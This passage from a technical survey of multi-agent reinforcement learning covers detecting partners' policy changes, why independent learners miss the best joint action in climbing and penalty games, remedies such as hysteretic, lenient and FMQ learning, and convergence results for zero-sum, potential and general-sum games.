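The two-speed version of Q-learning also beat strict turn-taking in almost all tasks. Part of its improvement over a single rate may come from extra tuning, since the two-speed methods have three settings to adjust instead of one. When Nekoei and colleagues limited both versions of Q-learning to 50 tuning trials, the two-speed version did better in only 7 of 10 tasks. The agents must also agree in advance on their learning rates and on when to rotate.

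### Detecting a change

If another agent keeps one policy for a long time and then switches abruptly, a learner can train normally and watch for the switch. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes two methods that do this. MDP-CL learns a model of the opponent, then a second one from newer data, and starts again from scratch if the two differ by more than a threshold. DriftER watches for a rise in the error rate of its predictions. *Efficiently detecting switches against non-stationary opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) proves that DriftER detects switches with high probability. But both methods assume that the opponent stays the same for long enough to model, and this assumption fails if the opponent learns at every step.

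An agent that already knows its opponent's possible policies can react faster when the opponent switches between them. In *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024), Mridul, Khan and colleagues give the agent a bank of known policies and a trained response to each. After every step, the agent adds an error of 1 − p to a running total, where p is the probability of the observed action under the policy it currently assumes. Suppose that policy goes left 80 per cent of the time and right otherwise. If the opponent is following it, the average error is still 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the opponent has switched to going left 20 per cent of the time, the average is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. The running total decays so that normal errors do not build up, and when it crosses a threshold the agent switches to the response for the most probable policy. The method beat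 ordinary PPO in a predator-prey game with sudden switches, but it needs to see the opponent's actions and has no trained response to a policy outside its bank.

Rewards alone are a much weaker signal. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a speaker to direct a listener to a coloured landmark, and changed the task after 20,000 episodes. Their detector smooths the returns, measures how much the smoothed values vary, and tests whether the recent variation differs from before. They compared it with simpler versions in three runs per condition. When the reward function changed, the results were:

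| Signal tested | Average delay in episodes | False alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Raw returns | 18,424 (detected in 1 of 3 runs) | 0 |
| Smoothed returns | 104 | 298 |
| Variation of smoothed returns | 251 | 11 |

The smoothed returns raised an alarm soonest, within 104 episodes of the change, but they had also raised one about every 67 episodes before anything changed, so that alarm is very weak evidence that they responded to the change. The full detector gave a false alarm only about every 1,900 episodes, so its alarm after 251 episodes is more convincing evidence. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva imposed these changes on the task from outside. The gradual drift caused by a partner's learning would be harder to detect, because the detector's variation measure responds most to abrupt changes.

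### Measuring the drift

Recent theory measures drift by the *total variation* distance between policies, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in their action probabilities. The partner's shift from 80 to 20 per cent left is a distance of ½(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. Malenfant adds up the distances between successive policies, so a single lasting shift counts once. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) instead adds up an opponent's distance from one fixed reference policy at every step, so the same shift can keep adding to the total while it lasts.

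Malenfant uses the first measure to ask how long something an agent has learned remains useful. Suppose that successful episodes usually contain a certain pattern, such as fetching a key before going to a door. If the other agents' policies move by at most d per update, the pattern is guaranteed to stay common among successes for about

$$\frac{m\,p_0}{d\,(H-1)}$$

episodes. Here m is how far the pattern's frequency can fall before it no longer counts as common, p₀ is the initial success rate, and H − 1 is the maximum number of steps. With m = 0.1, p₀ = 0.5, 20 steps and d = 0.0001, the guarantee lasts about 25 episodes. Since d is proportional to the others' learning rate, halving that rate doubles the guaranteed lifetime. An exactly solvable corridor task matched this inverse relation almost perfectly. The evidence from partners that actually learn is much thinner and consists of an exploratory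 reanalysis of eight pairings in a foraging game.

Drift can also mislead researchers who want to know whether agents influence each other. They commonly measure *transfer entropy*, which is how much one agent's past actions improve predictions of another's next action, compared with predictions from the second agent's past alone. They test whether a value is significant by comparing it with values from shuffled data. In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) applied this test to pairs of agents from separate training runs, which could not have influenced each other. The test reported influence in 100 per cent of pairs in a social dilemma and 99.95 per cent in a coordination game. The agents had all lowered their exploration rates over time, and shuffling across the whole run destroys that shared trend, so the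 trend in the real data is mistaken for influence.

Shuffling only within short blocks of training time preserves the trend, and it reduced false positives to 5.25 and 5.50 per cent, close to the intended 5 per cent. Discarding the early part of training, when exploration was still falling, gave 3.05 per cent in the social dilemma but 11.8 per cent in the coordination game. In a four-learner version of the social dilemma, both remedies left too many false positives, with 9.80 per cent for shuffling within blocks and 8.20 per cent for discarding the early data.

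## How independent learners miss the best joint action

When all agents receive the same reward, nobody gains by leaving the best joint action, so it is always an equilibrium. Independent learners still often settle on a worse one, even in games with a single state and three actions each. In such a game there is no next state to value, and the Q-learning update shrinks to

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,[\,r - Q(a)\,]$$

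The entry for an action is then a running average of the rewards it has brought. Independent learners can miss the best joint action because this average includes the rewards from every time the partner chose something unhelpful.

### Three small games

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, compared independent learners with joint-action learners in repeated games of this kind. Their *coordination game* has the same payoffs as the north-or-south table, with 10 if the two agents match and 0 if they don't. If both agents keep choosing at random, each action earns 5 on average, so neither looks better. With Boltzmann exploration and a falling temperature, a small preference that arises by chance grows, because when one agent chooses north more often, north earns its partner more on average. The independent learners coordinated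 quickly and reached each of the two conventions in about half of the trials.

Joint-action learners did only slightly better. They chose actions by expected value, weighting the value of each joint action by how often the partner had chosen its part in the past. The result is almost the same as the average reward an independent learner computes, so the joint-action learner's extra information has little effect on its choices.

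The *penalty game* adds a cost for failing to match, where k is zero or negative:

| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **Agent 1: b** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: c** | k | 0 | 10 |

Against a partner that picks at random, actions a and c each have an average reward of (10 + k)/3, and b has an average of 2/3. Action b therefore has the highest average reward when k is below −8. With k = −100, a and c each average −30. Once one agent plays b, the other's best response is also b, which gives a reward of 2. Claus and Boutilier found that the agents became less likely to reach either joint action with a reward of 10 as the penalty grew.

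In the *climbing game* there is only one best joint action, (a, a), and the agents can miss it by a longer route:

| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1: c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The agents almost always started by playing (c, c), which isn't an equilibrium. While agent 2 plays c, agent 1 can get 6 instead of 5 by switching to b. Agent 2 can then get 7 instead of 6 by switching to b too. They then stay at (b, b), because an agent that tries a on its own gets −30. Neither agent can raise the payoff from 7 to 11 by changing only its own action.

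Claus and Boutilier's theorem covers both kinds of learner in repeated games with common rewards. If the learning rate shrinks at the usual pace, every action keeps a positive probability, and exploration fades out, the probability that the agents are playing an equilibrium approaches 1. The theorem does not specify which equilibrium, so it holds whether they settle on (a, a) or (b, b). It also gives no useful bound on the time. As exploration fades, the agents take longer and longer to leave a joint action they have settled on, and a joint-action learner that has watched its partner play c a thousand times needs a lot of contrary evidence before it expects b.

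Joint-action learners can do better if they explore differently. Claus and Boutilier tried rating each action by the best reward it could bring if the partner cooperated. In the penalty game this worked badly on its own, because a and c look equally good and nothing makes the agents pick the same one. It worked when they multiplied the best reward by the estimated probability that the partner would make the matching choice. It also worked, and the agents lost less reward while learning, when they averaged the best reward with the ordinary expected value. The agents then reached a reward of 10 every time. An independent learner can't use either method, because it never sees its partner's actions.

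### Why the average misleads

The climbing game's trap is visible in the first few hundred steps, when both agents still choose nearly at random. For agent 1, the averages across the rows are

$$\frac{11-30+0}{3}=-6.33, \qquad \frac{-30+7+6}{3}=-5.67, \qquad \frac{0+0+5}{3}=1.67$$

so the only action that could earn 11 looks the worst. Agent 2 averages down the columns and gets −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67, so it drifts towards c as well. Action a becomes agent 1's best choice only if agent 2 plays it often enough. If agent 2 divides its choices between a and c, it must play a more than 31 per cent of the time; if it divides them between a and b, more than 73 per cent. But agent 2 has no reason to play a that often while agent 1 avoids it.

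This is called *relative overgeneralisation*, a term R. Paul Wiegand introduced in 2004 for a similar failure in evolutionary algorithms. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, define it as agents preferring a worse equilibrium to the best one because their actions in the worse one do better against arbitrary choices by the partner. It can occur without penalties. In their example, the payoff rows are 10, 0, 0; 0, 5, 6; and 0, 6, 7. The row averages are 3.33, 3.67 and 4.33, so the third action again has the highest average, although only the first can earn 10.

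This problem requires at least three actions per agent. With two actions and a common reward, average rewards can mislead one agent about the best joint action, but not both. Wei and Luke suggest that reinforcement learning researchers noticed the problem late because their test games tended to have few actions.

Matignon and colleagues list five reasons why independent learners fail to coordinate. Three of them are the sources of confusion described in the previous section: non-stationarity, the others' exploration and chance. The other two depend on the payoffs:

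- A *Pareto-selection problem* exists if there are several best equilibria and mixing them gives a worse result, as in the coordination game.
- An equilibrium is *shadowed* if an agent that leaves it alone can end up with less than the worst result of leaving some other joint action alone. In the climbing game, leaving (a, a) can cost an agent a reward of −30, while leaving (c, c) never brings less than 0, so (c, c) shadows (a, a).

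The penalty game with k = −100 has both problems. Fulda and Ventura prove a partial converse in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, using a similar notion of shadowing. If every agent has learned a best response, no agent's preferred action rules out its best joint action, and there is only one best joint action, then the agents will play it. An algorithm designer can therefore address the problems separately.

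### Learning more from good results than from bad ones

An independent learner can't see whether a bad result was the partner's fault, but it can assume so. Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed *distributed Q-learning*, in which each agent keeps only the best result that an action has ever brought:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \max\big\{\,Q(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big\}$$

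In the climbing game, agent 1's values rise to 11, 7 and 5, and agent 2's to 11, 7 and 6, so both choose a. The partner's exploration can't undo this, because a reward below the stored value never changes it. To deal with several best equilibria, an agent changes its policy only when its current action no longer has the highest value. In the penalty game, if the agents find (a, a) first, both adopt a and keep it, because a later reward of 10 from (c, c) only ties with it. The method has been proven to find an optimal joint policy in any Markov game with common rewards where both rewards and transitions are deterministic.

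A learner that only ever raises its Q-table entries must start them low. If every entry begins at 20 in a game whose best reward is 11, the learner never changes any of them and has no basis for choosing an action. Plain Q-learning would correct those starting values within a few dozen steps.

*Hysteretic Q-learning*, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, is less extreme. It uses a normal learning rate α for good surprises and a smaller rate β for bad ones:

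$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \begin{cases}\alpha\,\delta & \text{if } \delta \ge 0\\ \beta\,\delta & \text{if } \delta < 0\end{cases} \qquad \delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

An entry settles where its expected increases and decreases balance. With α = 0.1, β = 0.01 and a random partner, agent 1's values in the climbing game settle near 6.7 for a, 4.8 for b and 4.2 for c. The actions are now ranked correctly, although the values are not those of any actual joint policy.

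*Lenient learning* starts out forgiving and gradually becomes strict. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, argue that low rewards say little at the start, when the partner is mostly choosing actions it will later drop, and say much more once the partner has settled. Each action has its own temperature T(a), which falls a little every time the agent chooses that action. In Wei and Luke's version, the agent always learns from a result that is at least as good as its current estimate, and ignores a worse one with probability

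$$e^{-1/(\theta\, T(a))}$$

where θ sets how long the leniency lasts. Their default temperature starts at 50 and falls by 0.5 per cent per choice. With θ = 1, the agent at first ignores 98 per cent of bad results for an action. After it has chosen that action about 780 times it ignores 37 per cent, and after 1,100 times fewer than 1 per cent. In games with several states, the agent would visit the early states most and become strict there before it knew what the later ones were worth, so the update also passes some of the next state's temperature back.

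### Why optimism mistakes luck for a good partner

The argument for ignoring bad results assumes that the partner caused them. If the game's rewards are partly random, an action's highest past reward may just reflect luck. *Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Kapetanakis and Kudenko, 2002) studied independent learners in games with large penalties for failing to coordinate, and its noisy climbing games have become the standard test of this problem. In the partially stochastic version, (b, b) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of a steady 7. The average is unchanged, so (a, a) is still best, but once a distributed Q-learner has received the 14, it keeps that as its value for b despite every 0 and permanently ranks b above a.

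A hysteretic learner makes a milder form of the same error. At (b, b) its estimate settles near

$$\frac{14\,\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

which is 12.7 with the rates above, and so higher than the 11 from (a, a). To bring it below 11, β has to be more than about 0.27α. Yet if both agents are to prefer a to c while their partners are still choosing at random, β has to be less than about 0.14α. No fixed pair of rates meets both conditions. Matignon and colleagues report the same difficulty from their experiments: the more the others explore, the more optimistic the agents need to be, so β has to be tuned together with the exploration schedule.

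Lenient learners recover from the error over time. In a typical run that Panait and colleagues describe, both agents come to estimate the value of b at 14 and choose it often. This lowers b's temperature, so the agents stop ignoring its rewards of zero and their estimate falls towards 7. They then try other actions. Because they have seldom chosen a, its temperature is still high, and its estimated value reflects its good results but hardly any of its penalties. Both agents therefore move to a together.

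Kapetanakis and Kudenko's remedy leaves the Q-update alone and changes how the agent rates its actions. It is called the *frequency maximum Q-value* heuristic, or FMQ:

$$E(a) = Q(a) + c\,F(a)\,R_{\max}(a)$$

R_max(a) is the highest reward that action a has brought, F(a) is the fraction of the time that a has brought that reward, and c is a weight. An action gets a larger bonus if its best reward comes up regularly than if that reward was a rare fluke.

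The count behind F(a) causes a problem of its own. If an agent chooses a fifty times before its partner first joins it and they get 11, then F(a) starts at 1/50 and the bonus is negligible. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *A study of FMQ heuristic in cooperative multi-agent games*, found that, with a constant exploration rate of 10 per cent, FMQ solved even the deterministic climbing game only 23 per cent of the time. They reset the frequency to 1 whenever an action brings a new highest reward, and update it as a running average after that. With this change, success rose to 100 per cent. Their final version, *recursive FMQ*, also removes the weight c:

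$$E(a) = (1-F(a))\,Q(a) + F(a)\,R_{\max}(a)$$

In the partially stochastic game, agents that keep playing (b, b) get the 14 half the time, so E(b) = 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 14 = 10.5. Agents that keep playing (a, a) get 11 every time, so E(a) = 11. Action a therefore correctly scores slightly higher than b.

### How often each method finds the optimum

Matignon and colleagues tested these methods in 500 trials per game, with up to 5,000 repetitions per trial and settings tuned for each method. The table shows the percentage of trials that ended with the agents preferring the best joint action; a dash means they ran no test. In the fully stochastic game, every joint action has a noisy reward. For instance, (a, a) gives 10 or 12, (b, b) gives 14 or 0, and a mismatch between a and b gives 5 or −65.

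| Game | Plain | Distributed | Hysteretic | Recursive FMQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, k = 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Penalty, k = −100 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Climbing | 16 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Climbing, partially stochastic | – | 7 | 82 | 100 |
| Climbing, fully stochastic | – | – | 0 | 58 |

Plain Q-learning's 97 per cent success rate in the penalty game depends on an exploration temperature that starts at 5,000 and falls by 0.3 per cent per repetition. When Matignon and colleagues made it fall by 1 per cent instead, success dropped to 62 per cent, and at 10 per cent it dropped to zero. In the climbing game, plain Q-learning succeeded only 16 per cent of the time even with the best schedule they found.

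They left lenient learning out because it was hard to tune. Wei and Luke later included it in 10,000 runs per game, also with tuned settings. These are the percentages of runs that ended with a correct policy:

| Game | Plain | Distributed | Hysteretic | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing | 16.6 | 100 | 100 | 99.99 |
| Climbing, partially stochastic | 18.2 | 28.2 | 74.5 | 99.3 |
| Climbing, fully stochastic | 17.6 | 38.7 | 25.6 | 90.2 |
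| Several states, random transitions | 53.4 | 22.7 | 27.4 | 73.3 |

Hysteretic learning scored 26 per cent in the fully stochastic game here but 0 before, which shows how much these results depend on tuning. Lenient learning's lead is too large for tuning to explain, and Panait and colleagues had found a similar score for it, 93.5 per cent, in a slightly different version of the game. The last row comes from a game that Wei and Luke designed to cause relative overgeneralisation through random transitions. In that game, both kinds of permanent optimism did worse than no optimism.

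Leniency can fail late in training. Once the agents have become strict, a few exploratory moves can lower their estimate of the best action's value so much that they abandon it permanently. Wei and Luke call this *optimal policy destruction*. They reduced it by ending exploration abruptly when the average temperature falls below a threshold, a rule they had added only to prevent numerical overflow.

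### More agents and more states

Matignon and colleagues extended the penalty game to larger teams. The agents earn 10 if at least half of them play a and the rest play c, but −100 if fewer than half play a and the rest c. A safer combination of b and c earns about 2. Without noise, every method in the first table succeeded in at least 91 per cent of trials with up to five agents. With noisy rewards and four agents, recursive FMQ succeeded in 92 per cent of trials, compared with 14 per cent for hysteretic learning, 6 per cent for plain Q-learning and 0 per cent for distributed Q-learning. However, recursive FMQ works only in games with a single state, so it could not be used on the harder tasks.

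One of those was a pursuit task on a ten-by-ten grid. To capture the prey, two predators had to stand next to it, and one then had to move onto it while the other stayed put in support. Colliding or attacking without support incurred a penalty of 50. Moves failed at random and the prey wandered, so chance played a large part. After 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps, hysteretic learners made about 40 captures per trial and distributed Q-learners about 25. Plain Q-learners made the fewest captures but also incurred the fewest penalties, with 2,325 over the last 1,000 trials against 3,333 for hysteretic learners and 6,109 for distributed learners. An agent that discounts bad results takes more of the risks that coordination requires, but it also keeps making mistakes that have nothing to do with its partner.

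Plain Q-learning did better where shadowed equilibria mattered less than noise. In a pursuit task with four predators that saw one another only coarsely, it eventually learned to capture prey at a good rate, while distributed Q-learning did not learn to coordinate. In another task, 270 independent actuators moved an object across a surface. After 300 trials, plain Q-learners needed about 20 steps, compared with roughly three for the best policy, and hysteretic learners did about as well as plain Q-learners. Optimism is worthwhile only if bad results come mostly from partners that will later behave differently.

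### Deep networks and recent results

The two learning rates carry over easily to neural networks. *Deep Decentralized Multi-task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2017) combined hysteretic updates with recurrent Q-networks in tasks where agents must reach their targets together. If one agent strays, its teammates receive no reward even if they acted correctly. β was between 0.2 and 0.4, which is much less forgiving than the tabular settings above. The networks still overestimated the agents' returns.

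The method also changes the replay buffer. If agents sample old transitions independently, one may learn from experience collected early in training while another learns from more recent experience. With *concurrent* replay, all agents sample experience from the same timesteps, so their updates respond to the same joint behaviour. This requires a shared sampling schedule but no exchange of observations or actions.

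*Macro-Action-Based Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that using a smaller learning rate for bad surprises still assumes that they come from teammates' exploration and not from chance in the environment. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) brought leniency to deep networks, partly because β depends on how much the other agents explore.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put optimism on a firmer mathematical footing. They rate uncertain results by a formula from the theory of risk. For an action in a one-state game, it amounts to

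$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\log\, \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\kappa r}\big]$$

where the average runs over the partner's choices and κ sets the degree of optimism. When κ is close to 0 this is the ordinary average, and as κ grows it approaches the maximum. With κ = 0.5 and a random partner, agent 1's actions in the climbing game score 8.8, 5.8 and 3.1, so a again comes first.

In principle, this approach can separate the effects of partners' choices from those of chance, because it applies the formula only to the agents' choices and takes plain averages over random transitions. But an independent learner sees only the combined result, and the version for independent learners assumes that the environment has no random transitions. If such a learner applied the formula to the noisy rewards of (b, b), it would value (b, b) at 12.6 and prefer it to a guaranteed 11.

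Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small grid where the best position carries a penalty of 10 if the partner is one step off. Ordinary learning settled in a safe corner, while the optimistic version moved to the best position. This test used exact values instead of estimates from experience. In a second test, two agents learned from experience to balance a ball on a table, but the results are weak evidence for the method. Over ten runs, the best optimistic setting scored 169.2, hysteretic learning 167.9 and plain Q-learning 167.1. The lead over hysteretic learning is smaller than either method's standard deviation.

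Another option is to remove the safe choice from the task. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) confirms an earlier finding that agents tend to take a non-cooperative option whenever one is available. Many supposedly cooperative test tasks offer one because their generators check only that a solution exists, not that it requires more than one agent. The paper proposes a generator whose solver also certifies what cooperation each layout requires. Agents that never learned to coordinate may still score highly on tasks that lack this check.

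## What can be proved about independent learners

Claus and Boutilier's theorem applies to repeated games with common rewards. For other games, the guarantees depend mainly on how the agents' interests relate. They also differ in what each agent observes, whether all agents must run the same algorithm, and whether the guarantee covers the agents' current policies or only an average over time.

### Zero-sum games: circling the equilibrium

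In the earlier table with one hunter and its prey, the hunter gets 1 if both go the same way and −1 otherwise, and the prey gets the opposite. This is the game *matching pennies*. Let x be the hunter's probability of going north minus ½, and let y be the same for the prey. The hunter's expected reward is then 4xy and the prey's is −4xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where each goes north with probability ½.

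Suppose both agents follow the gradient of their own expected reward at the same time, in tiny steps:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=4y,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=-4x$$

Under these equations x² + y² never changes, so the policies circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. A hunter that favours north drives the prey south, the hunter follows, the prey goes back north, and so on. With steps of finite size η, the policies spiral outwards, because each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + 16η². With η = 0.05, the distance almost doubles in one lap of 32 steps.

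Over a lap of the circle, however, each agent goes north half the time on average, and the average reward is 0, as at the equilibrium. In *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (2013, first published in 2000), Singh, Kearns and Mansour proved a similar result for every game with two agents and two actions each. If both agents use gradient ascent with infinitesimal steps, either their policies converge to a Nash equilibrium or their average rewards converge to the rewards at a Nash equilibrium. When the agents have common rewards, their policies always converge. The theorem assumes that both agents know the payoff table and see each other's action probabilities.

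Averages can also converge in larger zero-sum games. The argument uses *regret*, which is the reward the best single action would have earned in hindsight minus the reward the agent actually earned. Suppose both agents' regret has fallen to at most ε per round, and the hunter has earned v per round. Then no single action would have earned the hunter more than v + ε per round against the prey's past policies, or equivalently against their average. Likewise, no single action by the prey would have held the hunter's average policy below v − ε. If both agents switch to their average policies, neither can gain more than 2ε per round by deviating.

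The agents may never play anything close to those averages while they learn. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras studied a broad family of low-regret algorithms in continuous time in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017). They proved that in zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every action, almost every path of the agents' strategies returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, even if the two agents use different algorithms from the family.

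Agents can stop circling by looking ahead. In the *extragradient* method, both agents take a trial step, measure the gradients there, and use them to update their original policies. In matching pennies with η = 0.05, the squared distance from equilibrium then shrinks by 3.8 per cent per step instead of growing by 4 per cent. The *optimistic gradient* method gets a similar effect from past gradients, without a trial step. *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm* (2022) proves that current policies converge in a class of games that includes zero-sum payoff tables if all agents use the optimistic gradient method with a constant step size and exact gradients. According to *The Harder Path* (2026), current policies can converge faster than averaged policies when agents have exact information, but far fewer results cover agents that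 see only noisy rewards for their own actions.

### Win or learn fast

Agents can also stop the circling by changing their learning rates. In *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate*, Bowling and Veloso (2002) proposed the rule "Win or Learn Fast" (*WoLF*), under which an agent learns slowly while winning and fast while losing. An agent is winning if its current policy earns more against the opponent's current policy than its equilibrium policy would.

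In matching pennies, the equilibrium policy always earns 0, so the hunter is winning whenever 4xy is positive. If the fast rate is four times the slow one, the distance from equilibrium halves every quarter-lap. The table shows each agent's probability of going north:

| Point in the lap | Equal rates: hunter, prey | WoLF: hunter, prey |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70, 0.50 | 0.70, 0.50 |
| One quarter | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.40 |
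| Half | 0.30, 0.50 | 0.45, 0.50 |
| Three quarters | 0.50, 0.70 | 0.50, 0.525 |
| Full lap | 0.70, 0.50 | 0.5125, 0.50 |

The current policies therefore converge, but the proof needs strong assumptions. *AWESOME* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2006) lists at most two agents with at most two actions each, infinitesimal steps, a known game with a single state, and an opponent whose action probabilities are visible. Both agents must also follow the rule. Bowling and Veloso's more practical version, for games with several states, has only experimental support.

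Conitzer and Sandholm's algorithm works with any number of agents and actions. Each agent computes an equilibrium in advance, and during play it needs to observe only the others' actions. It adapts to the others while their behaviour looks stationary, and otherwise returns to its part of the equilibrium. If all agents run the algorithm, their current policies converge to an equilibrium. If an agent's opponents eventually stop changing their policies, the agent learns a best response to them. But every agent must know everyone's payoffs and compute the same equilibrium, so this is not independent learning in the sense used here.

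### Zero-sum games with several states

The averaging argument requires expected reward to be linear in each agent's policy. In a Markov game it usually is not, because a policy also affects which states come up later. In *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021) instead give the two agents very different step sizes. The fast agent stays close to a best response, so the slow one in effect improves its return against a best-responding opponent. If the starting states give the agents enough access to the rest of the game, the slow agent does not get stuck at a poor local optimum, because against any fixed opponent, a policy that no small change can improve is already a best response.

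For a target error of ε, the slow agent's step size is proportional to ε^10.5 and the other agent's to ε^6. Ignoring constants, the slow agent's steps are about 30,000 times smaller when ε = 0.1.

The theorem covers two agents in a zero-sum game with finitely many states and actions, where every step has some chance of being the last. Each agent sees the state, its own actions and its own rewards. Both use a policy gradient with some random exploration, and they must agree in advance which of them will learn more slowly. After enough episodes, the slower agent's policy from a randomly chosen episode is within ε of optimal in expectation. The theorem gives no such guarantee for the faster agent, or for the slower agent's final policy.

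Daskalakis and colleagues asked whether agents' current policies could converge without the agents taking different roles. They saw the extragradient method converge in experiments on a simple one-state game, but could not prove that it always does. *Solving Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Problems exhibiting Weak Minty Solutions* (2022) also reports experiments in which related methods converge well in the same kind of game.

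Other algorithms have since settled the broader question for many zero-sum Markov games. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) proves that the current policies of two agents converge to equilibrium if both run the same algorithm with the same step sizes. Each agent sees only the states, its own actions and its own payoffs. After t steps, the gap to equilibrium is of order t^(−1/4), apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes roughly 16 times as many steps, compared with more than 500 times as many under the best earlier guarantee of this kind, from 2023.

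Zhang's algorithm keeps each agent's value estimates fixed until the agents have visited every state, and then changes them only slightly. This gives the agents time to adjust their policies before their targets change again. The proof assumes a limit on the expected time to get from any state to any other, whatever policies the agents follow. Many games have no such limit. On the ten-by-ten grid, for example, a hunter that always waits never reaches another square.

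### Potential games: climbing a common function

Agents with common rewards all try to increase the same number. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, extended this idea to agents with different rewards. A *Markov potential game* has a function Φ of the state and the joint policy such that, if one agent alone changes its policy, its return changes by exactly as much as Φ:

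$$V^i_s(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-V^i_s(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=\Phi_s(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-\Phi_s(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$$

Here V^i_s is agent i's expected return from state s. The earlier table of two hunters who disagree about where to hunt is a one-state example:

| Choice of hunters 1 and 2 | Rewards | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| North, north | 10, 7 | 10 |
| North, south | 2, 2 | 5 |
| South, north | 0, 0 | 0 |
| South, south | 7, 10 | 10 |

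If both hunters are going north and hunter 2 switches to south, its reward falls from 7 to 2 and Φ falls from 10 to 5, so both fall by 5. In each of the other three possible switches, the switching hunter's reward and Φ also change by the same amount.

The gradient of an agent's return with respect to its own policy therefore equals the gradient of Φ with respect to that policy. When all agents take a gradient step at once, together they take a single gradient step up Φ, though none of them needs access to Φ. If the steps are small enough, Φ keeps rising, so the policies cannot circle as they do in matching pennies. If no agent can improve its return by following its gradient, the policies form a Nash equilibrium.

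The theorem assumes that every agent runs this method with the same small step size and a separate probability for each action in each state. Each agent uses only the state and its own actions and rewards. With exact gradients, the agents reach a policy within ε of equilibrium in on the order of 1/ε² updates. If they estimate gradients from sampled episodes and keep exploring, this rises to the order of 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies the number of updates by 64 instead of four. The guarantee applies to policies that the agents actually use, but the last one may not be the best.

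It can be hard to tell whether a game with many states is a potential game. Leonardos and colleagues construct games in which every state is a potential game on its own but the full game is not, because the agents' actions also affect which state comes next. Other games have a potential even though some of their states are zero-sum.

Recent work allows the two sides of the equation above to differ by up to a fixed amount α. For such games, *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov $\alpha$-Potential Games* (2026) bounds how much agents could have gained by deviating, summed over training. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) describes this work as the first framework of its kind with finite-time guarantees for agents that learn fully online. Its own analysis covers games that need no potential because each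 agent controls a separate part of the state.

### General games and correlated equilibria

Outside these special classes, agents can aim for an equilibrium in which they coordinate through a shared random signal. Suppose the two hunters in the table above watch a coin toss and both go north on heads and south on tails. Each earns 8.5 on average. A hunter that sees heads expects its partner to go north, so it has no reason to go south. This is a *correlated equilibrium*, in which no agent gains by departing from its recommended action, even after seeing it. If the hunters instead randomise independently, each earns about 4.67 on average in the only equilibrium where they mix both actions.

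A *coarse correlated equilibrium* requires less. Each agent must decide whether to follow the signal before seeing it, and its only alternative is a policy that ignores the signal. Take the common-interest table, where matching earns 10, and give hunter 1 a third action, "wait", that earns both hunters 0. The signal recommends the following:

| Probability | Hunter 1 | Hunter 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
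| 40% | North | North | 10 |
| 40% | South | South | 10 |
| 20% | Wait | North | 0 |

A hunter that follows the signal earns 8 on average. Hunter 1 would earn 6 by always going north and 4 by always going south, and hunter 2 would earn 4 either way, so both prefer to follow the signal. Yet when hunter 1 is told to wait, it knows that its partner is going north and that it could earn 10 by going north too. The signal is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated one. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one.

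In a game with a single state, if each agent's average regret per round goes to zero, the empirical distribution of the agents' joint actions approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. This guarantee does not extend to the product of their separate average strategies.

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, found a way to reach such equilibria in Markov games with episodes of H steps. An agent keeps one value for each state and step, instead of one for each joint action. After acting in state s at step h, it updates

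$$V_h(s)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\,V_h(s)+\alpha_t\,[\,r+V_{h+1}(s')+\beta_t\,]$$

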